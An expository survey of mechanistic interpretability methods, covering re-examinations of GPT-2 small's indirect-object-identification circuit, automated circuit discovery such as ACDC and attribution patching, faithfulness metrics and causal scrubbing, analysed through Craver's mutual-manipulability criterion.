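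One way to apply Craver's criterion to connections is to treat the signal from one head to another as a part. Path patching is then the bottom-up test, and measuring whether the signal changes with the input is the top-down test. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) come close to running the top-down test on the IOI circuit in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. Their method traces credit for the answer backwards through a single run, without patching, and divides the credit that reaches each attention head among the earlier components that contributed to its query, keys and values.

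Across 100 IOI sentences, they found all three connections they checked where Wang and colleagues had placed them. The S-inhibition heads contributed to the name movers' queries every time, usually ranking first, but contributed to the name movers' keys only 48% of the time. Duplicate token and induction heads contributed to the S-inhibition heads' values at least 95% of the time, and previous token heads contributed to the induction heads' keys 98% of the time. This agreement is valuable because the two methods have little in common.

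Chen and colleagues then compared IOI sentences with sentences that have three different names. In layers 2 to 6, components of the published circuit appeared as contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the three-name sentences, while other components lost at most 19 points. This is the pattern sought in a top-down test. The drop was only about 15 points in layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads, and there was almost no drop in layer 0, which contains two of the duplicate token heads. The measure counts how often a component contributes, not what it contributes, so it would not detect a head that always contributes but changes its output. Still, the observational support is weaker for the connections in layers 0, 7 and 8 than for those in layers 2 to 6.

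Even testing every connection does not establish whether the connections together form an active route, because each patch holds its own set of other activations fixed.

### Re-examinations of the circuit

*CircuitKIT* (2026) calls IOI the most-replicated task in circuit research and uses Wang and colleagues' classes of heads to check six automated search methods. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), among others, uses the published circuit to study how networks compensate for damage. Because these studies rely on the circuit, it matters how well it describes the model's behavior on sentences other than those its discoverers tested.

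Wang and colleagues tested one variation themselves. If the network finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the share of cases in which the network wrongly ranked John above Mary rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding another mention of John instead lowered the share from 0.7% to 0.4%. They derived the prediction from the circuit, but concede that someone could have thought of the example without it.

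The isolated circuit processes these sentences differently from the full network. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the two repeated names in the full network, but strongly favours the second "John" when everything outside the circuit is ablated. This preference helps the circuit avoid the wrong answer, but it is absent from the network the circuit is supposed to explain. Recordings from an isolated circuit are therefore a poor substitute for recordings from the intact network.

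Ordinary IOI sentences on which GPT-2 small goes wrong expose a similar problem. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the circuit's choice of name with the network's. Under mean ablation the two agreed on 99.5% of the sentences that the network completed correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. In the other cases the circuit gave the right answer where the network had not. Errors are so rare that they hardly affect an average, and faithfulness came out at 0.956 on their scale. (The score depends heavily on the type of ablation, a problem that also affects automated searches.)

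Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts and restored 63 more combinations of head and position. In a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, this raised the circuit's agreement with the network on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case, the restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, so that the circuit reproduced the network's wrong answer, Courtney, instead of the right one, Sara. Because relevance depends on the phenomenon, the original 26 heads can still be the right mechanism for choosing the correct name, but they are not the whole mechanism by which GPT-2 small chooses a name.

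*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) checks the order of the steps. It identifies small subspaces of the activations that carry the answer, one at the second mention of the subject and one at the last position, and removes them separately and together. If information passes from the second mention to the last position in a single chain, removing either subspace should destroy performance. In GPT-2 small, removing the one at the second mention reduced the score to 0.52, where chance is 0.5, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' diagram. Removing the one at the last position left a score of 0.83, so either that subspace missed part of the signal or the network has another way to deliver it.

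In five other models, including larger versions of GPT-2, removing either subspace alone left scores of at least 0.72, while removing both left at most 0.55. This looks like two routes working in parallel. However, in three of the five, removing a larger subspace at the second mention was enough, so removing the smaller one may have left some of the signal behind.

Networks of the same design can also produce the same behaviour with different circuits. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that switches the answer when an experimenter copies their activations from another sentence. To switch it at least 90% of the time, GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five other models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random starting point, needed two each. At a 95% threshold, some of those five needed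 two heads and others three. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit because the heads only have to carry the answer, and everything before them can stay unchanged.

Other tasks may not have compact circuits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' three criteria to a model that learns labels from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads preserved only about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a circuit is a small part that reproduces the whole model's behavior.

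## Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues had to choose each path patch in the light of the last, which is slow work even in a small model. If the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, the connections that carry one node's output to another. Automated circuit discovery leaves the search to a program. The researcher still decides what to look for, and most methods then follow the same steps:

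1. Choose a task, a set of prompts that elicit it, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a measure of performance.
2. Divide the network into nodes and edges.
3. Score every edge by how much the measure changes when the edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
4. Keep the edges that score above a threshold.
5. Corrupt everything else and evaluate how well the remaining circuit does the task.

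Greater-Than is a much-used task. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 17. The measure is the probability of those endings minus the probability of the rest. The corrupted prompts use start years ending in 01, which rule out almost no endings.

### ACDC

Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, compares the circuit's predictions with the full network's by their KL divergence. If the network gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the circuit gives it $Q(t)$, the divergence is

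$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is 0 when the two agree completely and positive otherwise. ACDC then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with a circuit $H$ that contains every edge of the network $G$.
2. Take the node nearest the output and try to remove the edges that lead into it, one at a time. To remove an edge $e$, give it its value from the corrupted prompt.
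3. If $D(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move on to the next node, and continue back to the input.

ACDC removes edges permanently, so it tests each edge in a network already damaged by earlier removals. The order of the tests can therefore matter, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which it did.

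On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit. Results on other tasks depended heavily on the measure and the corrupted prompts. With the logit difference, for example, ACDC never recovered the negative name movers of the IOI circuit, because removing them improves the score. With the KL divergence, which measures any departure from the network's predictions, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

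The team also ran ACDC on tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms by a program called tracr, so the correct circuit was known. ACDC recovered it perfectly at any threshold when removed edges were set to zero, but did poorly when they were given values from corrupted prompts. One likely reason is that some edges carry the same value on the original and corrupted prompts, so patching cannot detect them.

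### Attribution patching

ACDC needs a separate run of the network for every edge it tests. The cost is worse for smaller components. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from gradients. If $L$ is the measure and $u$ is any activation, the effect of patching $u$ from the corrupted run into the clean one is approximately

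$$(u_{\text{corrupt}} - u_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

Two forward runs give the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients, however many components there are. The formula has the same two factors as the product formula for the four-unit network, but its slope comes from the clean run alone. The estimate is therefore exact only if the measure changes linearly between the two values.

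Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges, averaged the absolute scores over many prompts, and kept the top $k$ edges. This recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but the individual estimates were poor. When the task was to complete a Python function's documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. A rough ranking was evidently enough to find many of the right edges, and running ACDC on the edges that were kept improved the result.

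The method cannot use KL divergence as its measure. The network's divergence from itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the gradient at the clean run is 0 and every edge gets a score of 0.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which the linear estimate misses important components. The first is saturation. When only one key varies, an attention weight is an S-shaped function of how well that key matches the query. If the match score falls from 6 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimated drop is 0.015, about 3% of the true one. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

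The second problem is cancellation. Suppose that a component raises the measure by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −10, the component's score is 0. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect in the estimate.

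One recommended approach is to use attribution patching as a filter and then check the highest-scoring components by real patching. This check removes false positives but doesn't recover components whose scores were mistakenly low, so the approach also includes patching random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect the filter could have missed. Other methods improve the attribution estimate itself. EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two inputs, while *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

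### What the pruning rule discards

Under Craver's 2007 rule, a part is irrelevant only if it fails both tests, but ACDC discards an edge if a single patch to it has little effect. A patch can have little effect on several quite different kinds of part.

| Part | Why the patch has no effect | Craver's 2007 verdict | Lies between input and output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing condition | Its value is the same in both runs | Open | Yes |
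| Sterile effect | It has no influence on the output | Open | No |
| One of two redundant causes | The other cause is enough | Relevant | Yes |
| Constant with no influence on the output | Both of the first two reasons | Irrelevant | No |

Pruning correctly removes the sterile effect and the unconnected constant. But it also removes the standing condition, because the researcher chose inputs on which that part does not vary. It can also remove a redundant cause, even though that cause passes both of Craver's original tests.

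In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller illustrates redundancy with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Because the bottle still breaks when only one rock is removed, a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller then imagines a question-answering network in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and either can make a third neuron predict the name of a country. On questions that contain both kinds of term, patching either detector alone changes little.

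A small network shows how the search methods treat such a case. Let $a = x$, $b = x$ and

$$y = \min(1,\; a + b).$$

At $x = 1$, setting $a$ or $b$ alone to 0 leaves $y$ at 1. The slope of $y$ with respect to each unit is 0, because the sum is already past the limit. A method that scores the units separately, by real patching or by gradients, therefore discards both and returns a circuit that cannot do the task. ACDC discards whichever unit it tests first, then keeps the other because removing both lowers $y$ to 0. The resulting circuit works, but which unit it contains depends only on the order of the tests.

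Both units change with the input, and setting either to 1 at $x = 0$ raises $y$ to 1. Both are therefore relevant under the 2007 criterion. Their relevance is undecided under the 2021 revision, because they fail the inhibitory test, as a kidney does.

Backup heads are a related case. Mueller compares a backup head to Billy's rock, which arrives after Suzy's and breaks nothing, but would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers. ACDC's pruning criterion gives no grounds for keeping a backup head while the main head remains in the circuit. Researchers can find such heads by first ablating the components they already know about. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because researchers don't know which components to remove together. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where similar causes usually add up, so that removing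 one has a measurable effect.

His remedy is to keep a component if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if injecting a high activation into it produces the behaviour. This would recover both units in the small network. But it would also keep unit $d$ of the four-unit network, which can drive the output although no input activates it. Injecting only values that the component takes on real inputs avoids this mistake.

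Pruning by the final output can also leave out the earlier steps of a mechanism. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in the model Pythia 70M. Its nodes were features, patterns that a separate algorithm had extracted from the activations. A feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not explain how the network computed it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature's activation instead of the final output, he found a chain leading to it, from features that detect particular numbers, to features that detect lists of numbers, to features that detect increasing sequences. In Craver's terms, he had changed the phenomenon, which changed which parts were relevant to it.

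### Scoring the result

Researchers evaluate discovered circuits by the same standard measure used for the IOI circuit, faithfulness. Miller and colleagues, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the network and measure the output. They argue that in some respects no choice is simply correct, because the ablation helps to define the task. For example, zero ablation requires the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the network output a name at all, while mean ablation requires only the parts that pick the right name.

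Search methods are commonly graded by how much of a hand-found circuit they recover. This is a problem because a program that uses a different ablation from the original researchers may correctly return different edges. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the hand-found circuits, including the IOI circuit with its 1,041 edges, probably contain unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

Shi and colleagues replace the single score with three statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024):

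- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full network should have the same chance of outperforming each other.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full network's performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should significantly change its performance, after a correction for testing many edges.

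The independence test addresses the weakness of pruning most directly. If ACDC returns only one of two redundant chains, the circuit can pass the other two tests, but the other chain can still do the task, and its performance will track the network's. According to the literature review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity like these.

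*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a standard way to compare search methods. In its circuit track, each method produces either circuits of several sizes or importance scores from which to build them, and is scored by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A method's rank therefore does not depend on one convenient threshold. The benchmark also keeps a private test set so that developers cannot tune a method to the examples that determine its rank.

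A version of EAP-IG that averages gradients over changes to the network's input had the best average performance on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition in which entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Filtering makes sense when the instability is noise, but it could also remove a component that matters only on some inputs.

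A method that does well on average across circuit sizes can still do worse than another at a particular size. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues on a copying task, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the network's accuracy in models with at least 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed three to five times as many edges to be comparably faithful. It ranks edges separately, so the top few may not form a connected path.

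### Phantom specialization

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a network uses two mechanisms when a search returns different circuits for two kinds of input. They used sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", in which the network should predict D, and varied only how common the words were in the training data. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

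Two circuits from the same band had slightly more edges in common than two from different bands, and the share of edges that appeared in all five conditions was generally smaller in larger models, which made the circuits look specialised. But repeating the search within one band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three samples from the same band. A circuit was still 99–102% as accurate on data from another sample as on data from its own sample.

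To see whether the differences between bands mattered, the team took the edges common to all five conditions, added a band's specific edges, and measured how much the accuracy rose on that band and on the others. The ratio of the two gains is the transfer efficiency:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other bands}}{\text{gain on the band's own data}}.$$

| Pythia model | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions | Accuracy of the common edges alone, relative to the full circuit | Transfer efficiency |
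|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 73.7% | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| 160M | 50.7% | 66.9% | 92.6% |
| 410M | 36.4% | 53.3% | 96.4% |
| 1B | 38.9% | 44.7% | 94.4% |
| 1.4B | 27.2% | 13.7% | 97.0% |

So edges that ACDC found only with rare words seemed to help almost as much with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but perform the same computation. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in all but the smallest model.

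The transfer efficiencies need some caution because the gains match the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuits, yet the team reports that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added sets may therefore have included edges that several bands share, which would push the ratio towards 100%. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits from low-frequency words reached 92.1% accuracy on high-frequency words, but circuits from high-frequency words reached only 71.7% on low-frequency words.

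The team also copied the residual stream from a run on one band into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied run at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both runs used the same band. This supports a shared format, but it is weak evidence about how the models computed the answer, because the copies went into late layers (layer 23 of 24 in one model), where the stream may already contain the answer. The repeated searches within one band are the strongest evidence that different edges can do the same job, because they do not depend on comparing rare and common words.

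Redundancy explains how this can happen. When the network has several routes to an answer, ACDC can remove any one of them, and a small difference in the data can determine which, as the order of the tests does for $a$ and $b$ above. An edge's absence from one ACDC circuit is then poor evidence that it is irrelevant. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This reduces noise, but may still drop genuine components if each run keeps a different redundant route.

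A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This raised the accuracy of the common edges by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit can look almost perfect on such a test because information flows through connections that the search rejected.

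### Proposing a circuit from recordings

ACDC and attribution patching combine the top-down and bottom-up tests into a single number. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) separates recording from intervention by using recordings to select a candidate group of heads, then ablation to determine whether the group is a circuit.

For each of 2,000 prompts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token, and marked it as above or below that head's median. A statistical model then estimated which heads tended to be above their medians together, and a clustering algorithm sorted the heads into groups. Xu also used labels from earlier work, such as "attends to the previous token", to choose the groups, so the search made some assumptions about function. He then zero-ablated one promising group at a time and compared the damage with that from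 ablating five random sets of the same size, a step he calls the closure test. He measured the loss ($-\log p$ of the right token), the right token's logit, and the network's accuracy.

| Model and text | Heads ablated | Change in loss | Average change in loss for random sets | Change in the right token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, artificial sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, artificial sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
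| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |

The first four groups pass the closure test, but the second passes only weakly, and Xu considers it too diffuse to be a circuit in the usual sense. The clearest result is OLMo on natural text, where the ablation cut accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating each random set slightly reduced the loss. The results on artificial sequences are less convincing. These sequences were meant to make the model copy a repeated pattern, but OLMo predicted the right token only 1% of the time even before the ablation, which is too rarely to test which components produce the copying.

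Xu recommends the right token's logit as the main measure, and reads the large drop in Pythia on natural text as damage that later layers partly repaired. The definition of the loss suggests a simpler explanation. Since $-\log p = -z + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z$ is the right token's logit,

$$\Delta\text{loss} = -\Delta z + \Delta \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

With $\Delta z = -3.00$ and a change in loss of 0.05, the last term must have fallen by 2.95. Most of the drop in the logit therefore came from a general lowering of the logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The group does seem to matter, though much less than the drop in the logit suggests, because accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, well beyond the effect of the random sets.

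OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. On natural text, the method found no useful grouping of OLMoE's heads until Xu sorted the prompts by their route through the model. One set of prompts then produced groups that matched the earlier labels better than those from any of ten random divisions of the data. But ablating the chosen heads improved the model's predictions, and did so more on the other prompts than on the prompts used to find the group.

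Xu concludes that the group is not a circuit, since removing a circuit should do damage. Mutual manipulability requires only a change in the phenomenon, which can be an improvement. Requiring damage would also exclude the negative name movers, which ACDC missed when it optimised the logit difference. The OLMoE result shows that the heads in Xu's group do not support good predictions on this text, but not that they are irrelevant to what the model predicts. Xu also notes that zero ablation is destructive and that a gentler intervention might give a different result.

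Xu's recordings show only that certain heads vary together across prompts of one kind, so the first stage is not quite a top-down test either. A shared sensitivity to text length, for example, could produce the same grouping. Recording the chosen heads on sequences with and without a repeated pattern would provide the missing comparison.

Xu also looked at the two kinds of evidence at different stages of training and found that either can appear without the other. Early in Pythia's training, the heads that would become previous-token heads already attended to the previous token at more than twice the level Xu requires to classify a head, but ablating them did no damage. This is the pattern of a sterile effect. In OLMo, the heads that would later attend to the first token of the text did not yet favour it, but ablating them already lowered accuracy much more than ablating random heads. This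 resembles a standing condition, although the heads may have been responding to something other than the one token Xu checked.

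## Causal scrubbing: testing what a hypothesis leaves out

A search such as ACDC returns a set of edges but does not show what information they carry. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety research group Redwood Research, introduced a test for hypotheses that cover both. Such a hypothesis specifies which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and which differences between inputs each part responds to. If the hypothesis is right, no other difference should affect performance. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces every activation with one from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and measures how much of the performance remains.

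The path-patching tests of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also change everything outside a hypothesis at once. Causal scrubbing goes further and changes the values of the parts named in the hypothesis, as long as each new value matches the old one on the feature that the part is supposed to compute.

### The procedure on a small example

Redwood's example is a network that receives three numbers and should answer whether the first or the second is above 3. Units $A$, $B$ and $C$ each receive all three numbers, and unit $D$ combines their outputs into an answer. The hypothesis is that $A$ checks the first number, $B$ checks the second, and $D$ answers yes if either check succeeds. Unit $C$ and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

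1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes.
2. For $D$, draw an input that has the same answer under the hypothesis, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For $A$, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, say (6, 2, 1). Keep the 6 and take the other two numbers from a random input, so that $A$ runs on, for example, (6, 5, 3).
4. For $B$, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number is above 3, say (1, 3, 9). Keep the 3 and randomise the rest, so that $B$ runs on, for example, (4, 3, 2).
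5. Run $C$ on a random input.
6. Compute $D$ from these three activations and score its answer against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

Under the hypothesis, $A$ should output yes and $B$ should output no, so $D$ should still output yes. If $A$ also depended on the third number, randomizing that number would disturb $A$'s output and raise the average loss over many reference inputs.

The result is usually expressed as recovered loss:

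$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact network's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the network's outputs are paired at random with the right answers. A score of 100% means the replacements left the average loss unchanged. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction.

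### Parentheses and induction heads

Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers already had an explanation of the network, which they divided into three claims:

1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 tell the output whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones. Head 2.1 signals whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative.
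2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely only on the first position, where head 0.0 has recorded the proportion of opening parentheses.
3. Head 2.1 relies on a separate check of the nesting depth at each position.

The first claim alone recovered 93% of the loss. Adding the second lowered the score to 88%, adding the third instead lowered it to 84%, and all three together scored 72%. More specific claims score lower because they let the algorithm make more replacements. The full hypothesis combines up to 51 inputs in a single run, 42 of which feed head 2.1. That head checks for a fault at any position, so one misleading replacement can change its output.

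A score of 72% is hard to interpret. The random baseline has a loss of 4.30, so 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.2. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57 and score 87%. The scrubbed network does worse because it is very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. Its answers may still contain more information about the strings than a constant guess. One author later admitted to being confused about what recovered loss means, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

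*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a second experiment, on a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. When a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later breaks off at "Mrs. Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley". In the standard account of the head's queries, keys and values, only the keys depend on an earlier head. The researchers tested this account one part at a time and then as a whole. They scored the results on a scale where 0% was the loss when the induction heads received an unrelated text (0.213) and 100% was the intact model's loss (0.160).

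| What the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads' average contributions from the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the exact attention of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
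| As in the third row, but for queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account's claims about keys and values look nearly right when tested alone, but the joint score of 35% shows how much the account omits. The best score, 91%, came from a hypothesis that left four heads unscrubbed, and the researchers were not satisfied with it because it claimed too little about those heads. The hypothesis in the last row is more specific but scores five points lower. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got a similarly low score for the standard account, but this is not fully independent evidence against it, because Goldowsky-Dill also co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*.

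Buck Shlegeris, another author, regards such negative results as the method's main contribution. They led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network that is not a toy. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, one researcher reports that an explanation of how toy networks do modular arithmetic held up quite well under a similar test.

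### Testing joint irrelevance

Craver holds that an explanation of a mechanism should include all and only the relevant parts. Mutual manipulability provides evidence that each part, tested individually, is relevant. An experimenter could confirm every part on a list this way without learning whether the list is complete. Causal scrubbing tests the joint claim that all unlisted parts and all other differences in the input are irrelevant. If that claim is true, the list contains all the relevant parts.

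Causal scrubbing does not test whether every part listed in a hypothesis is relevant. Listing an irrelevant part exempts it from random replacement, but replacing it would not have changed the score anyway. Detecting irrelevant parts requires a separate test, such as the minimality test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

Testing everything jointly helps detect redundancy. In the network from the discussion of automated search, $a = x$, $b = x$ and $y = \min(1, a + b)$. If 0 and 1 are equally common inputs, the right output is $x$, and a hypothesis includes only $a$, scrubbing keeps $a$ at the right value but draws $b$ from a random input. When $x = 0$, $b$ is then 1 half the time, and the output is wrong. The average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for random pairing, so the hypothesis recovers only 50%. A hypothesis that includes neither unit recovers 0%. Some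 redundancy still goes undetected, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' majority vote, where two voters included in the hypothesis can always outvote the third.

Causal scrubbing also uses a weaker notion of irrelevance than Craver's. Redwood's researchers allow a behaviour to depend on the usual values of an "unimportant" part, as long as it does not depend on which input produced them. They therefore replace the part's values with values from other inputs instead of zeros or averages. In the four-unit network, resampling leaves the standing condition $k$ unchanged, so a hypothesis that includes only $a$ scores 100%. Scrubbing also lets a hypothesis omit the sterile effect $s$, which Craver's 2007 rule leaves undecided. A perfect score can therefore show that the omitted parts carry no information the behaviour needs, but those parts may still include standing conditions.

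Causal scrubbing only partly satisfies matching. Each activation of an omitted part comes from an ordinary input, but the named parts may have to process combinations of activations from dozens of inputs. The hypothesis implies that these combinations are harmless, so a low score counts against it. Still, the network might work roughly as described on ordinary inputs and fail only on combinations that never occur naturally.

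### How false hypotheses can pass

A vague hypothesis passes easily because it allows few replacements. Under the hypothesis that every difference between inputs matters, the algorithm can replace nothing, so the score is 100%. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives a less obvious example, a network that takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. The hypothesis that the network checks whether $x_0 > x_1$ passes perfectly because the two conditions are equivalent, even though the hypothesis leaves out the reciprocals that the network computes. A reply in the discussion points out that a hypothesis which breaks the calculation into steps exposes each step to replacement and can fail. Scores are therefore most informative when the competing hypotheses are about equally specific.

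An overly detailed hypothesis can have the same effect when the dataset is small. If no other input shares the feature that a part supposedly computes, the only permitted replacement is the original input, so the claim goes untested.

Causal scrubbing did well on equally specific hypotheses in a test with a known answer. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* used a network that adds four digits from left to right and tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. The true order had no scrubbed loss, and neither did the order with the first two digits swapped, which gives the same intermediate sums. For the other orders, the loss grew with the number of intermediate sums they got wrong.

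Errors can also cancel. Suppose that $x$ and $n$ are independent random bits, the right answer is $x$, and the network outputs $x + n$. Its squared error equals $n$, which averages 0.5. The hypothesis that only $x$ affects the output is false, but scrubbing replaces $n$ with another random bit, so some answers improve, equally many get worse, and the average error remains 0.5. Random pairing gives an average error of 1, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. This kind of cancellation can happen only if the network already makes mistakes, since otherwise no answer could improve.

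One remedy is to compare losses input by input, which would reveal the changes here. Another is to use the most damaging replacement that the hypothesis allows. In the example, that means always setting $n$ to 1, which reduces the recovered loss to zero. One could defend using the average by arguing that researchers sometimes want to explain average performance, and that an explanation need not reproduce random errors. This defense works if the phenomenon is the average error of 0.5, because the average does not depend on which inputs have $n = 1$, but it does not work if the phenomenon is the network's output on each input.

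Breaking up correlations inside the network can also raise a score. In the parenthesis experiment, a hypothesis about head 2.1 scored 77% when the head's entire input at each position came from one string. When the researchers split that input into pieces and drew them from different strings, the score rose to 84%, even though the hypothesis was now more specific. Mixing the pieces evidently weakened misleading signals that would have stayed intact in a single string. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the score most. Here an adversary could require all the pieces at each position to come from the same string, which would return the score to 77%.

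Even a genuine high score does not show that the named parts compute what the hypothesis says. The algorithm checks only whether a part treats the right inputs as equivalent, so it cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Features that often occur together are nearly as hard to separate. When the researchers left the first parenthesis out of the hypothesis and supposed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, they still recovered 88%. They could tell that a feature was missing only by comparing this score with the better hypothesis's 93%.

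### Where causal abstraction gives a different verdict

Causal abstraction can catch some errors that scrubbing misses. It treats a hypothesis as an algorithm and checks whether the same intervention has matching effects in the algorithm and the network. Suppose a network copies a bit and the hypothesis is that it inverts the bit. Both operations divide the inputs into the same two groups, so scrubbing makes only replacements that leave the output unchanged, and the score is 100%. Patching a 1 into a run with input 0 exposes the error, because the network outputs 1 where the hypothesis predicts 0.

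Causal scrubbing does not run this test, because it only uses replacements that should leave the behaviour unchanged. A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested adding interventions that should change the behaviour. The reply was that these might push the network so far from its ordinary activations that even a correct hypothesis would fail. Patching from ordinary inputs reduces this risk but does not remove it.

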